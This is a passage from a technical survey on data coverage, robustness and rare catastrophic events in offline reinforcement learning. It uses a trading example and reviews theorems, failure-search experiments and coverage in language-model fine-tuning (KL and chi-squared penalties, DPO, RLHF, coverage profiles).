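We can apply this to the trading day by adding a step on the evening before, so that a transition determines the kind of day. With σ = 0.01, the probability of a crash can rise from 0.0004 to 0.0058. The sensible policy then cuts in a crash on 0.58% of days, compared with 0.02% in the log, so C_rob is 29 instead of 2. This partly addresses the problem of a market that changes after the log ends, because the coefficient now accounts for a stated amount of change.

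The sample requirement is of the order of

S · C_rob · H^5 / (P_min · σ² · ε²)

records, up to logarithms. P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the robust policy faces in the original environment. The theorem also requires a minimum number of episodes, whatever the accuracy. This minimum is proportional to 1 divided by the product of two numbers: the share of the rarest logged pair at its step and the smallest transition probability in the logged region. For the trading day these are 0.0002 and 0.0004, so the minimum is about 12.5 million days, or 50,000 years. The rarity of crashes, which was missing from the average guarantees, therefore appears twice.

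Shi and Chi prove that the factor 1/P_min is unavoidable for some large uncertainty sets. For P_min = 0.0004, their proof covers radii between about 1.8 and 2.8, at which crashes could occur on roughly 31% to 45% of days. For small radii, their lower bound does not contain P_min. The factor 1/σ² in their upper bound also looks too large there, since it grows without limit as the radius σ shrinks to zero, while the problem at radius zero is the ordinary one and needs only a finite sample.

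Robust planning can lower returns even with unlimited data. If the trader cannot predict crashes, holding has a worst-case return of −4.8 at σ = 0.01, compared with −0.6 for cutting. A robust learner therefore cuts every day, and if the original estimate was correct, it gives up 0.64 a day.

### Can an event missing from the data enter the set?

KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that had probability zero. If the log contains no crash, the estimated probability of a crash is zero, and no finite radius is large enough to include a distribution in which one can occur. The same holds for CVaR, since multiplying zero by 1/τ leaves zero.

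Other distances behave differently. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) allows sets based on KL divergence, chi-squared distance, total variation or Wasserstein distance. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some outcomes to others. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it moves. The table assumes a log of 2,500 days and a radius of 0.01. For the Wasserstein distance, it also assumes that the crash is a market move of −20% and that the closest move on a calm day is −1%.

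| Restriction on the set | Highest crash probability, no crash in the log | Highest crash probability, one crash in the log |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR with τ = 0.05 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.0058 |
| Chi-squared distance | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Total variation | 0.0100 | 0.0104 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

Sets defined by total variation or Wasserstein distance can include a crash that never appeared in the data, provided the designer listed crashes among the possible states. He and Parker's algorithm for games, which uses a distance equal to twice the total variation, explicitly assumes that the learner already knows which transitions are possible. Its sets shrink as data accumulate. With two possible kinds of day and 95% confidence, the set after 2,500 days without a crash still allows a crash probability of up to 2.7%, about 23 times the 0.12% limit calculated directly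 from a log without crashes.

Even if the uncertainty set includes environments with crashes, the learner still needs data on how to act in them. If some environment in the set contains crashes and the log has no record of the robust policy's action there, C_rob is infinite. A designer who estimates each state separately must therefore choose between a set that excludes unseen crashes and a guarantee that fails for lack of coverage. Assumptions about features can relax this requirement for coverage of each state. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, prove an offline guarantee for total variation sets in environments that are linear in known features, but such results depend on the features being right.

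Shi and Chi's penalty shows how awkward the first option can be. It shrinks as the square root of the number of times the rarest observed next state occurred grows. With σ = 1 and a constant of 1, a log of 2,500 days without a crash gives a penalty of about 7% of the maximum. If the log contains one crash, the penalty rises to the maximum, the same as with no data. The theorem avoids this by requiring a log long enough for the rarest transitions to have occurred, but a trader's ten-year log is too short to meet that requirement.

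### Safety constraints

Another approach keeps expected return as the objective and adds constraints, such as a minimum score for safe behaviour. Standard methods adjust a penalty for violating each constraint, which requires estimating how badly every intermediate policy violates it. The logged data may not cover those policies, even if it covers the best one.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids this by optimising over density ratios and policies together. The method needs coverage of only one optimal policy, and the number of samples it requires grows as 1/ε². The function classes must contain that policy's density ratio and the value functions of all candidate policies, and must satisfy a further condition that excludes false solutions.

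The result is a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints. Both the constraints and the tolerance concern expected returns, so a policy can meet the guarantee despite rare violations. Suppose the safety score is 0 on days when the trader holds in a crash and 1 on all others, and the required average is 0.9999. Always holding scores 0.9996, which falls short by 0.0003 and is within a tolerance of 0.001. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0003 takes on the order of 11 million days of data, before accounting for coverage or the size of the function classes.

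### Rewards with heavy tails

The guarantees so far assume that returns have a known maximum and minimum. Financial losses may have no such limit, and in a heavy-tailed distribution a single observation can largely determine the average of thousands.

Sébastien Bubeck, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi showed in 2013 that bandit algorithms don't need bounded rewards if they estimate averages more carefully. One method, median of means, splits the records into groups, averages the rewards in each group and takes the median of these averages. If the rewards have finite variance, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), as it does for bounded rewards. If the variance is infinite but the moment of order 1.5 is finite, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

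Taking the median of group averages protects the estimate against extreme observations, but it can hide the extreme losses that matter to a trader. Suppose the log has 2,500 days of holding, with one crash that cost 1,000 and a gain of 1 on every other day. The ordinary average is 0.60. If the days are split into 25 groups of 100, 24 groups average 1 and one averages about −9, so the median is 1 and the crash has no effect on it. The theorem still holds, because the standard deviation is about 20 and, with a log factor of 5, the error bound is about 0.9, which is larger than the actual error of 0.4.

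### Asking a mentor

Learning by trial and error fails if the first serious mistake ends the process, for example by bankrupting a trader. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed letting an agent in this situation defer to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing safe policy. Their agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over a set of world models. Under an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing unprecedented events. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent is idealised and ignores limits on computing power.

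*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, 2024) studies a more concrete version. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A payoff of 0.9996 every day gives a nearly perfect average, but the product over 2,500 days is only 37%.

They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help in a constant share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and the learner can transfer knowledge between similar situations, the share of rounds in which it asks and its average loss relative to the mentor both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner asks when it is considering an action that it has seen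 the mentor take only in situations too different from the current one.

This approach relies on a mentor who knows what to do in a crash instead of data that covers crashes. The agent would ask the mentor about a market move of −20% after years of 1% moves, but not about a crash that looks like a calm day when the market opens. The mentor also has to answer before prices fall further.

### Disasters from misperception

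In *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024), Hyunin Lee and colleagues argue that rare disasters, which are often attributed to unpredictable changes in the environment, can also occur in an unchanging environment because people misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is. Their framework uses distortion functions to turn true probabilities and rewards into perceived ones. It defines a black swan as a very harmful event that has a small positive probability but that people treat as impossible.

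Suppose a trader rounds every probability below 0.001 down to zero, including that of a crash, and builds a simulator with the rounded values. A learner could draw unlimited data from the simulator, with excellent coverage of every state in it, and still never prepare for a crash. Correcting the trader's belief would help. If the only problem were a short log, more years of real data would be enough.

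The hypothesis is mainly a set of definitions, and psychological evidence supports it only in part. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. Misperception can therefore also make a trader too cautious. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn probabilities from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, partly because their small samples often contain none. In such cases the two accounts overlap, since the misperception comes from missing data.

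## Experiments on coverage and on rare failures

The theorems give guarantees that hold even in the hardest environments that satisfy their assumptions, so a neural network trained on a particular dataset may do much better than the guarantee. It may also do worse, because networks rarely satisfy the assumptions. Researchers study how coverage affects performance in practice by training the same algorithm on different datasets from one environment. Rare failures need a different kind of experiment, because an ordinary test may not contain any.

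### Early results with fixed datasets

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used a simulated hopping robot and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One agent collected data, and a second learned from that data without acting. There were three datasets: a million steps with a lot of random noise in the actions, a million steps from a fully trained agent, and the data from an agent that was still learning, which both agents trained on at the same time.

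In all three cases, the second agent did much worse than the first. The third case is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. But only the first agent could correct an overestimate by trying the action, and the second agent's value estimates became unstable. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. Their remedy, BCQ, restricts the policy to actions that resemble those in the records. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games when all the data came from one policy. Existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ did better than the other offline methods.

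Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues measured coverage directly in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They counted the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and divided by the count for a dataset of the same size recorded over an online learner's whole training run. They also measured quality, the average return of the logged episodes on a scale from a random policy to an expert. They built 150 datasets from six deterministic environments, five ways of collecting data and five repetitions, then ran nine algorithms five times on each dataset, which produced 6,750 trained policies.

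| Type of algorithm | Data that gave good results |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with no restriction on the policy | High coverage |
| Imitation of the logged actions | High quality |
| Methods that keep the policy close to the data, such as BCQ | High coverage, high quality, or a moderate amount of both |

This is roughly what the theory predicts, since unrestricted Q-learning needs all-policy coverage, while cautious methods need only single-policy coverage, which high-quality data provide.

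However, the count is only a crude substitute for the density ratio. In the trading-day example, a log with a single record of each action in a crash gets the same score as an equally long log with a thousand crashes, because both contain all four state-action pairs.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, collected datasets of a million steps each without any task in mind. They used eight exploration methods that seek novelty or variety, plus random actions. They then added rewards for a specific task and trained five algorithms on the data. TD3, an online algorithm with no protection against missing data, usually beat three algorithms designed for fixed datasets. This suggests that pessimism helps little when coverage is broad enough.

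One experiment with a simulated walking robot compared exploratory data with data from an agent that had learned to stand. Across four tasks, the exploratory data improved performance by 106% on average. The standing agent's data was good for learning to stand but not for learning to walk, run or flip.

More exploration did not always help. With a robot arm, random actions produced better data than all eight exploration methods, which sent the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. In terms of density ratios, data from those positions leaves a smaller share for the positions that a good policy visits.

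In one case from the same experiments, networks did far better than the simplest bounds. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a learner with a separate estimate for each state would learn almost nothing from a million steps. Yet the networks came close to solving two tasks, standing and walking, with a single dataset. The feature-based coefficients are meant to measure this kind of generalisation between states.

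### When broad data beat expert data

Current work often uses OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. In its main tasks, a learner must use logged data without rewards to learn to reach any requested goal. Researchers can also change the settings of the data collection scripts and rerun them.

In one test, Park and colleagues varied the random noise in an expert's actions as a robot arm moved a cube. The learned policy succeeded 99% of the time with the right amount of noise and 6% of the time with none, even though single-policy coverage would suggest that noise-free expert data are close to ideal. The noise probably matters so much because a network reproduces the expert only approximately, and after a small error it may be in a state that does not appear in a noise-free log.

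The maze tasks gave the opposite result. A four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, and the table gives success rates in the medium-sized maze for three kinds of data. The noisy expert walks to random goals. The short episodes come from the same kind of expert but each cover at most four cells of the maze. The exploring robot picks a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise.

| Algorithm | Noisy expert | Short expert episodes | Random exploration |
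|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, which plans through intermediate goals | 96% | 94% | 37% |
| CRL, which learns the values of the logged behaviour | 95% | 53% | 3% |
| GCIQL, which estimates optimal values | 71% | 29% | 13% |
| GCBC, which imitates the log | 29% | 45% | 2% |

Park and colleagues describe the exploration data as having high coverage and extremely low quality. In the next larger maze, no algorithm succeeded more than 10% of the time with this data, while the best reached 91% with the noisy expert's data. The exploration data may cover the whole maze, but the learner has to assemble a long route from many short, aimless pieces.

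Random data works much better in scheduling. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a policy to assign jobs to machines so as to finish all the work as early as possible. Schedules from a random rule were better training data than those from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. The learner needed only 10 to 25 example problems, typically 1% to 5% of the data that online methods use. Performance correlated significantly with coverage but not with data quality.

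They give two reasons why scheduling is unusual. First, every decision has an immediate reward, and these rewards add up exactly to the objective. Second, every schedule for a given problem contains the same number of decisions, so a random scheduler makes as many decisions as a good one. By contrast, a robot that moves at random may fall over within seconds, and its log will contain little data about later states.

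*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) also found a strong correlation between coverage and performance in games with very many players. Data quality was a weaker predictor, except when the data was purely expert or purely random. So a count of state-action pairs can predict performance well, but it can fail badly on tasks with long routes, as in the ant maze.

### A thousand times more data

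If coverage is good and performance is still poor, the theorems suggest collecting more data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They chose four very hard tasks from OGBench and removed goals that might require skills outside the data. To check coverage, they used the same data-collecting scripts on versions with fewer objects, which the algorithms could solve.

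All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks, which involves moving eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%. Making the network 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve them. In the central guarantee, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so a thousandfold increase in data should reduce it by a factor of about 32. The plateau suggests that some assumption other than coverage fails, such as completeness or the learner's ability to find the best fit.

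Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the long horizon. They built a chain of up to 4,096 states, each with one correct action, where any mistake sends the agent back to the start. The data covered the chain evenly. One learner updated its values one step at a time and another 64 steps at a time. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with the distance from the goal.

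This fits the earlier proofs, in which Bellman errors add up along an episode. If every update had a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 over 4,096 updates, but 0.64 over 64 longer updates. A new method that shortens the horizon for both values and actions was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

Results from 2026 are much the same. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) describes an algorithm with strong results on the 50 OGBench tasks that most papers use. The algorithm's average score was 40.6 on 185 further tasks, for which no competing method had published a full set of results.

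*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a planning method on smaller and smaller random subsets of the maze data. It divides the floor into squares half a unit wide and counts how many each subset reaches. This count leaves out the robot's posture and speed, and it does not separate coverage from sample size, as the theory does. A random subset of episodes comes from the same data distribution μ as the full dataset, so the concentrability coefficient stays the same while n falls, and the number of squares reached falls with n. The paper presents its results as evidence that the method stays competitive with less data, not that it can do without coverage.

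Recombining old records can also improve coverage. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) relies on the fact that objects often do not affect each other during a step, so the learner can combine one object's movement from one record with a second object's movement from another. In the video game Pong, this more than doubled the effective amount of data. A small trader's position does not affect the market, so one logged crash could be combined with every position the trader might hold. But all these artificial records would share the same fall in prices, and recombination would not add crashes to a log that had none.

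### Searching for failures

Good average performance can hide a failure that is too rare to show up in testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The tester can choose the starting condition, which is the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester who samples starting conditions at random needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is more episodes than it took to train the agent (fewer than 300,000).

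To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the agent's probability of failure from its starting condition. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so they used existing records of failures from earlier in its training, when it was weaker. The search draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

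| Median number of episodes to find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starting conditions that led to failures in training | Not useful | 10,000 |
| Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Retesting the starting conditions that had caused earlier failures is a reasonable shortcut, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions while still failing on others.

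Finding a failure does not tell the tester how common failures are. For that, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling. If p(x) is the natural frequency of a starting condition x, and f(x) is its predicted probability of failure, they test it with a frequency q(x) proportional to

p(x) · √f(x)

and give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x). If the predictions are right, no other choice of q gives a less noisy estimate.

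Suppose that 1% of starting conditions are hard and lead to failure 1% of the time, while the rest lead to failure once in 100 million episodes. Random testing finds about one failure per 10,000 episodes. The formula makes 91% of the test episodes hard ones, so a failure turns up about every 110 episodes. Each counts as 0.011 of a failure, so the average is still the true rate of 0.0001.

In the experiments, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The method also helped to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly revealed the weak ones and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

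The weight p(x)/q(x) is a density ratio, and the method depends on coverage as much as any offline learner does. Suppose another 1% of starting conditions are just as dangerous but the predictor rates them as safe, so the true failure rate is 0.0002. Random testing would find one failure from this overlooked group per 10,000 episodes, while guided testing would find one per 110,000. A guided test of 10,000 episodes has a 91% chance of missing them all, and its estimate would then be about half the true failure rate.

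Uesato and colleagues suggest running both kinds of test in parallel, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

### Making rare events more common

Choosing the starting condition does not help if the rare event happens by chance later in the episode, so the tester has to change the environment. In *Reinforcement learning in the presence of rare events* (2008), Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup studied this for events that do not depend on the agent's actions. They assumed a simulator in which the experimenter can raise the probability of the event, and used importance weights to correct for the change. They proved that the learned values still converge, and tested the method on random decision processes and a network planning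 problem.

A market crash is an event of this kind for a small trader. Suppose a simulator raises its daily probability from 0.0004 to 0.2. A run of 2,500 days then contains about 500 crashes instead of one. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002, and each calm day a weight of 0.9996/0.8, or about 1.25. If every crash costs 1,000, estimating the average loss from crashes to a given accuracy takes about 1/625 as many simulated days as it would at the original probability.

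Nobody can do this with only a log, or in a live market that the trader cannot influence. Copying the only crash record in a log 500 times would add no information about how crashes differ.

The weights also depend on the true crash probability, which cannot be estimated from the simulator. One crash in 2,500 days gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.00001 to 0.0022 for the daily probability. If a crash costs 1,000, the average loss is then between 0.01 and 2.2 per day, and running the simulation longer does not narrow this range.

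The largest reported gains come from testing self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose when the surrounding traffic makes dangerous manoeuvres, and importance weights to correct for the extra danger. Most moments on the road carry no risk of a collision, so they removed those moments from the training and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary test driving.

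Henry Liu and Feng describe the underlying problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are rare, and they can happen in a huge number of ways because a traffic scene has so many variables. Most driving records therefore contain no information about these events, and a learner that relies on the few useful ones gets very noisy estimates.

### Who describes the rare event?

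All these methods need a description of the event before they can make it more frequent. In physics, *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) trains a model to produce rare paths. For example, a random walk of 100 steps ends at its starting point without going below it about once in 640 attempts. The method learns new step probabilities that make such walks common. But the experimenter first has to assign a weight to every path, with high weights for paths that show the event and lower ones for near misses. The experimenter must also be free to change every step of the process.

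The humanoid counted as failing when its head dropped below a certain height. The predictor learned which starting conditions lead to this failure, on the assumption that strong agents fail in similar ways to weak ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like those of earlier agents. The driving tests similarly depend on the model of how other drivers behave. They can measure how a car responds to a sudden lane change, but if the model leaves out objects falling from a lorry, more test miles will not show how the car responds to them.

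An agent could instead learn from the first disaster. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, store every catastrophic state-action pair in a shared table and forbid all agents from repeating it. In a simple test environment, this led to fewer catastrophes and higher returns than standard methods. The method does not prevent the first occurrence of each catastrophe, and the table helps only if the same state can recur, which almost never happens with continuous variables such as prices.

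The agent also has to know which action was the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues assume that it learns this from a source such as a simulator that can run backwards or experts like those who investigate plane crashes. They describe a chain of states in which disaster is unavoidable from the first state onward. The last action before the disaster looks like the mistake, but the real mistake was entering the chain. Similarly, a trader who loses everything in a crash may have made the decisive mistake weeks earlier, by building up a position too large to sell in time.

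## Coverage in the training of language models

A language model is also a policy, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict text from a large corpus, which produces a base model, and then adjust it using rewards or human preferences. In this second stage the model learns mostly from responses generated by itself or a closely related model, so what it can learn depends on which responses the base model is likely to generate.

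### Prompts and responses

The prompt is the starting state s, and each later state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The environment is therefore a tree like the earlier one, where covering states means covering whole episodes. For this reason, theorists usually treat a complete response as a single action a. The density ratio is then π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), where π is the target policy and π_ref is the base model, or whichever reference model wrote the responses.

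The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a solution depends on ten choices that the base model gets right half the time, and every other token is certain, the ratio is 2 at each choice and 1,024 for the whole response.

Suppose the base model answers a maths problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is 0.999^k, which drops below 5% at k = 2,995. A policy that always answers correctly, and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct responses, has a density ratio of 1,000 for each correct response. If there are a thousand equally likely correct responses and another policy always gives the same one, its density ratio for that response is a million, although both policies are always correct.

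Reinforcement learning starts slowly on such a problem. A common method samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. With 16 responses per group, 98.4% of groups contain no correct response. In those groups, all 16 responses get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

### What a KL penalty allows

Developers usually keep the model close to π_ref with the KL regularisation described earlier, which penalises the logarithm of the density ratio and is weaker for larger η. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy's score on a learned reward model rises while its true quality falls. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can have a density ratio of the order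 of e^(ηR), which is about 22,000 for R = 1 and η = 10.

Their remedy is to penalise the ratio itself as well as its logarithm. The penalty on the ratio corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the ratio from 1. Under the combined penalty, the best policy's ratio is at most on the order of 1 + ηR, which is 11 in the same example.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a bad response that π_ref writes once in 1,000 attempts, and 0 to everything else. With η = 10, the best policy writes the bad response 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.9% of the time under the combined penalty. The calculation is the same if the reward model is right and the response is the correct answer to the maths problem. Under the combined penalty, the model would still solve the problem in fewer than one attempt in 100, so a developer who trusts the reward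 needs a much weaker penalty.

Huang and colleagues build the combined penalty into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy directly on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They call the result χPO and prove that, with a suitable η, its loss relative to a comparison policy is at most of the order of

V · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

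Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and V bounds the differences between the rewards that the policies in Π imply. C is the second-moment coefficient of the comparison policy alone, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst policy in the class. The factor e^(2R) comes from the assumed model of human choice, in which the odds of preferring one response grow exponentially with its advantage in reward. The best η depends on C, which the developer does not know. Choosing η without knowing C gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C.

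An example from the same work has four possible responses. A safe response has reward 1/2 and probability 1/2 under π_ref. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner is not told which. The fourth response also has reward 0. With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then swap their rewards. If it does, DPO with η = 20 produces the rare response with reward 0 96% of the time. χPO with the same η produces it 0.5% of the time and otherwise nearly always produces the safe response. A stronger KL penalty helps DPO, but even at the best setting, η of about 7, its expected reward is 0.03 below that of the safe response, compared with 0.003 below for χPO with η = 20.

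KL divergence is also an average over responses, so even a large increase in the probability of a rare response can add little to it. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the KL divergence grows by only 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.014, which a developer who monitors nothing else would hardly notice. The same change adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average density ratio, so a chi-squared penalty of ordinary strength would rule it out.

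### Why sampling during training helps

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the pairs and then samples new responses from the policy as it trains. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two methods need different coverage, although many researchers had regarded them as equivalent because both start from the same KL-regularised objective.

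Suppose there are three possible responses and π_ref produces only the first two. DPO may give both slightly too little probability. The error on the data is small, but the missing probability goes to the third response, for which the density ratio is infinite. Song and colleagues show that DPO can therefore score minus infinity on the KL-regularised objective unless the data cover every policy.

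RLHF calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it penalises the third response as soon as the policy starts writing it. If the learned rewards never exceed R in absolute value, the final KL divergence is at most 2Rη, and only policies within that distance of π_ref need coverage. This condition can still be hard to meet, because a policy with KL divergence D can have a ratio as large as e^(D/π(a|s)) for a response. That is about 10^43 when D = 1 and the policy writes the response 1% of the time. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering a single good policy is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

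HyPO is a hybrid method that trains on fixed preference pairs, like DPO, but calculates a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a task of summarising online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. HyPO still won less often than PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, but it needs less computation because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

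### The base model as a limit on exploration

Sampling helps only if it produces useful responses. Low coverability means that some data distribution would cover every policy well, but a developer must start with the base model's distribution. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi studied how much this matters for learners that can reach the enormous space of responses only by sampling from a model. They counted reward labels separately from computing time.

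"Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?" proves that, for a class of models that are linear in known features, a learner does not need good coverage to learn from few labels. Labels for a few informative responses are enough if those responses determine the features' weights. But the learner first has to find such responses, and the base model's coverage of near-optimal responses sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm in the paper's framework. The paper's algorithm roughly reaches this limit.

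For the maths problem, the limit is on the order of 1,000 samples. If a second problem has a success rate of one in a billion, a better exploration bonus will not make its solution easy to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi show that, under further assumptions, a learner can explore from partly written responses, which makes the running time depend on coverage of single tokens. In the example with ten choices, the relevant ratio would then be 2 instead of 1,024.

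### The coverage profile

If later training depends so much on the base model's coverage, developers need to know which kind of pre-training provides it. They usually judge pre-training by the average prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure, the coverage profile:

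Cov_k = Pr[ π_D(a|s) / π̂(a|s) ≥ k ]

Here π̂ is the trained model, π_D is the distribution of responses in the training data, and the probability is over responses drawn from π_D. Cov_k is the share of those responses that are at least k times less likely under π̂ than under π_D. Chen and colleagues prove that this share determines, up to constants, how often a developer who draws k responses from the model and keeps the best one will fail. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, the failure rate is at most about ten times Cov_(k/10).

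The part of the prediction loss that training can remove is the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. The average limits the tail only loosely:

Cov_k ≤ KL / ln(k/e)

The KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. At 0.01 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 10, and the bound for k = 1,000 is 1.7, which is too large to be informative. To bring the bound down to 0.1, k would have to be about e^101.

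Actual coverage can be much better than this. For models that are linear in d features, Chen and colleagues prove that training on n responses reduces Cov_k to about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, almost regardless of the responses' length. The KL divergence can be as large as H/(4n), where H is the number of tokens. The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact best fit. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on a few examples at a time, can make coverage depend on length again, but normalising the size of each update removes this dependence.

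Part of the improvement comes from giving little weight to rare responses that the model misses. Suppose a model learns to predict the kind of trading day from a log without crashes. The best-fitting model gives crashes a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_k is only 0.0004 for any k of 2 or more, because crash days are the only ones the model fails to cover. The model scores very well on this measure, yet it would never produce a crash, however many samples were drawn. The coverage profile detects responses to which the model gives too little probability, but it weights them by how often they occur in the data distribution.

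Coverage can also get worse while the loss improves. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data contained one of them. One rule determined that path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily. Coverage improved at first and then deteriorated, as the model fitted the common rule more closely and the rare one less closely.

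A version with only two answers, in which the common rule applies to 90% of the graphs, shows why. If the model gives each rule's answer half the time, its average loss is 0.69. If it gives the common rule's answer 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.33, the lowest possible value. But the share of graphs with at least one correct answer in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to 96.5%. If the rare rule applied to only 0.04% of the graphs, the model with the lowest loss would need about 7,500 attempts for a 95% chance of giving that rule's answer.

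For large k, the coverage profile predicted success in the graph experiment better than the KL divergence did. But a developer cannot calculate the profile for an ordinary corpus, because π_D is unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing saved versions of a model with each other instead. For each version, they count the held-out responses that another version makes at least k times as likely, and repeat the count for every other version. They then choose the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method selected better versions than choosing the lowest loss did.

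### New abilities or better use of old ones

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to maths or programming problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues examined what this training adds. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them when k was large. They concluded that the training made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

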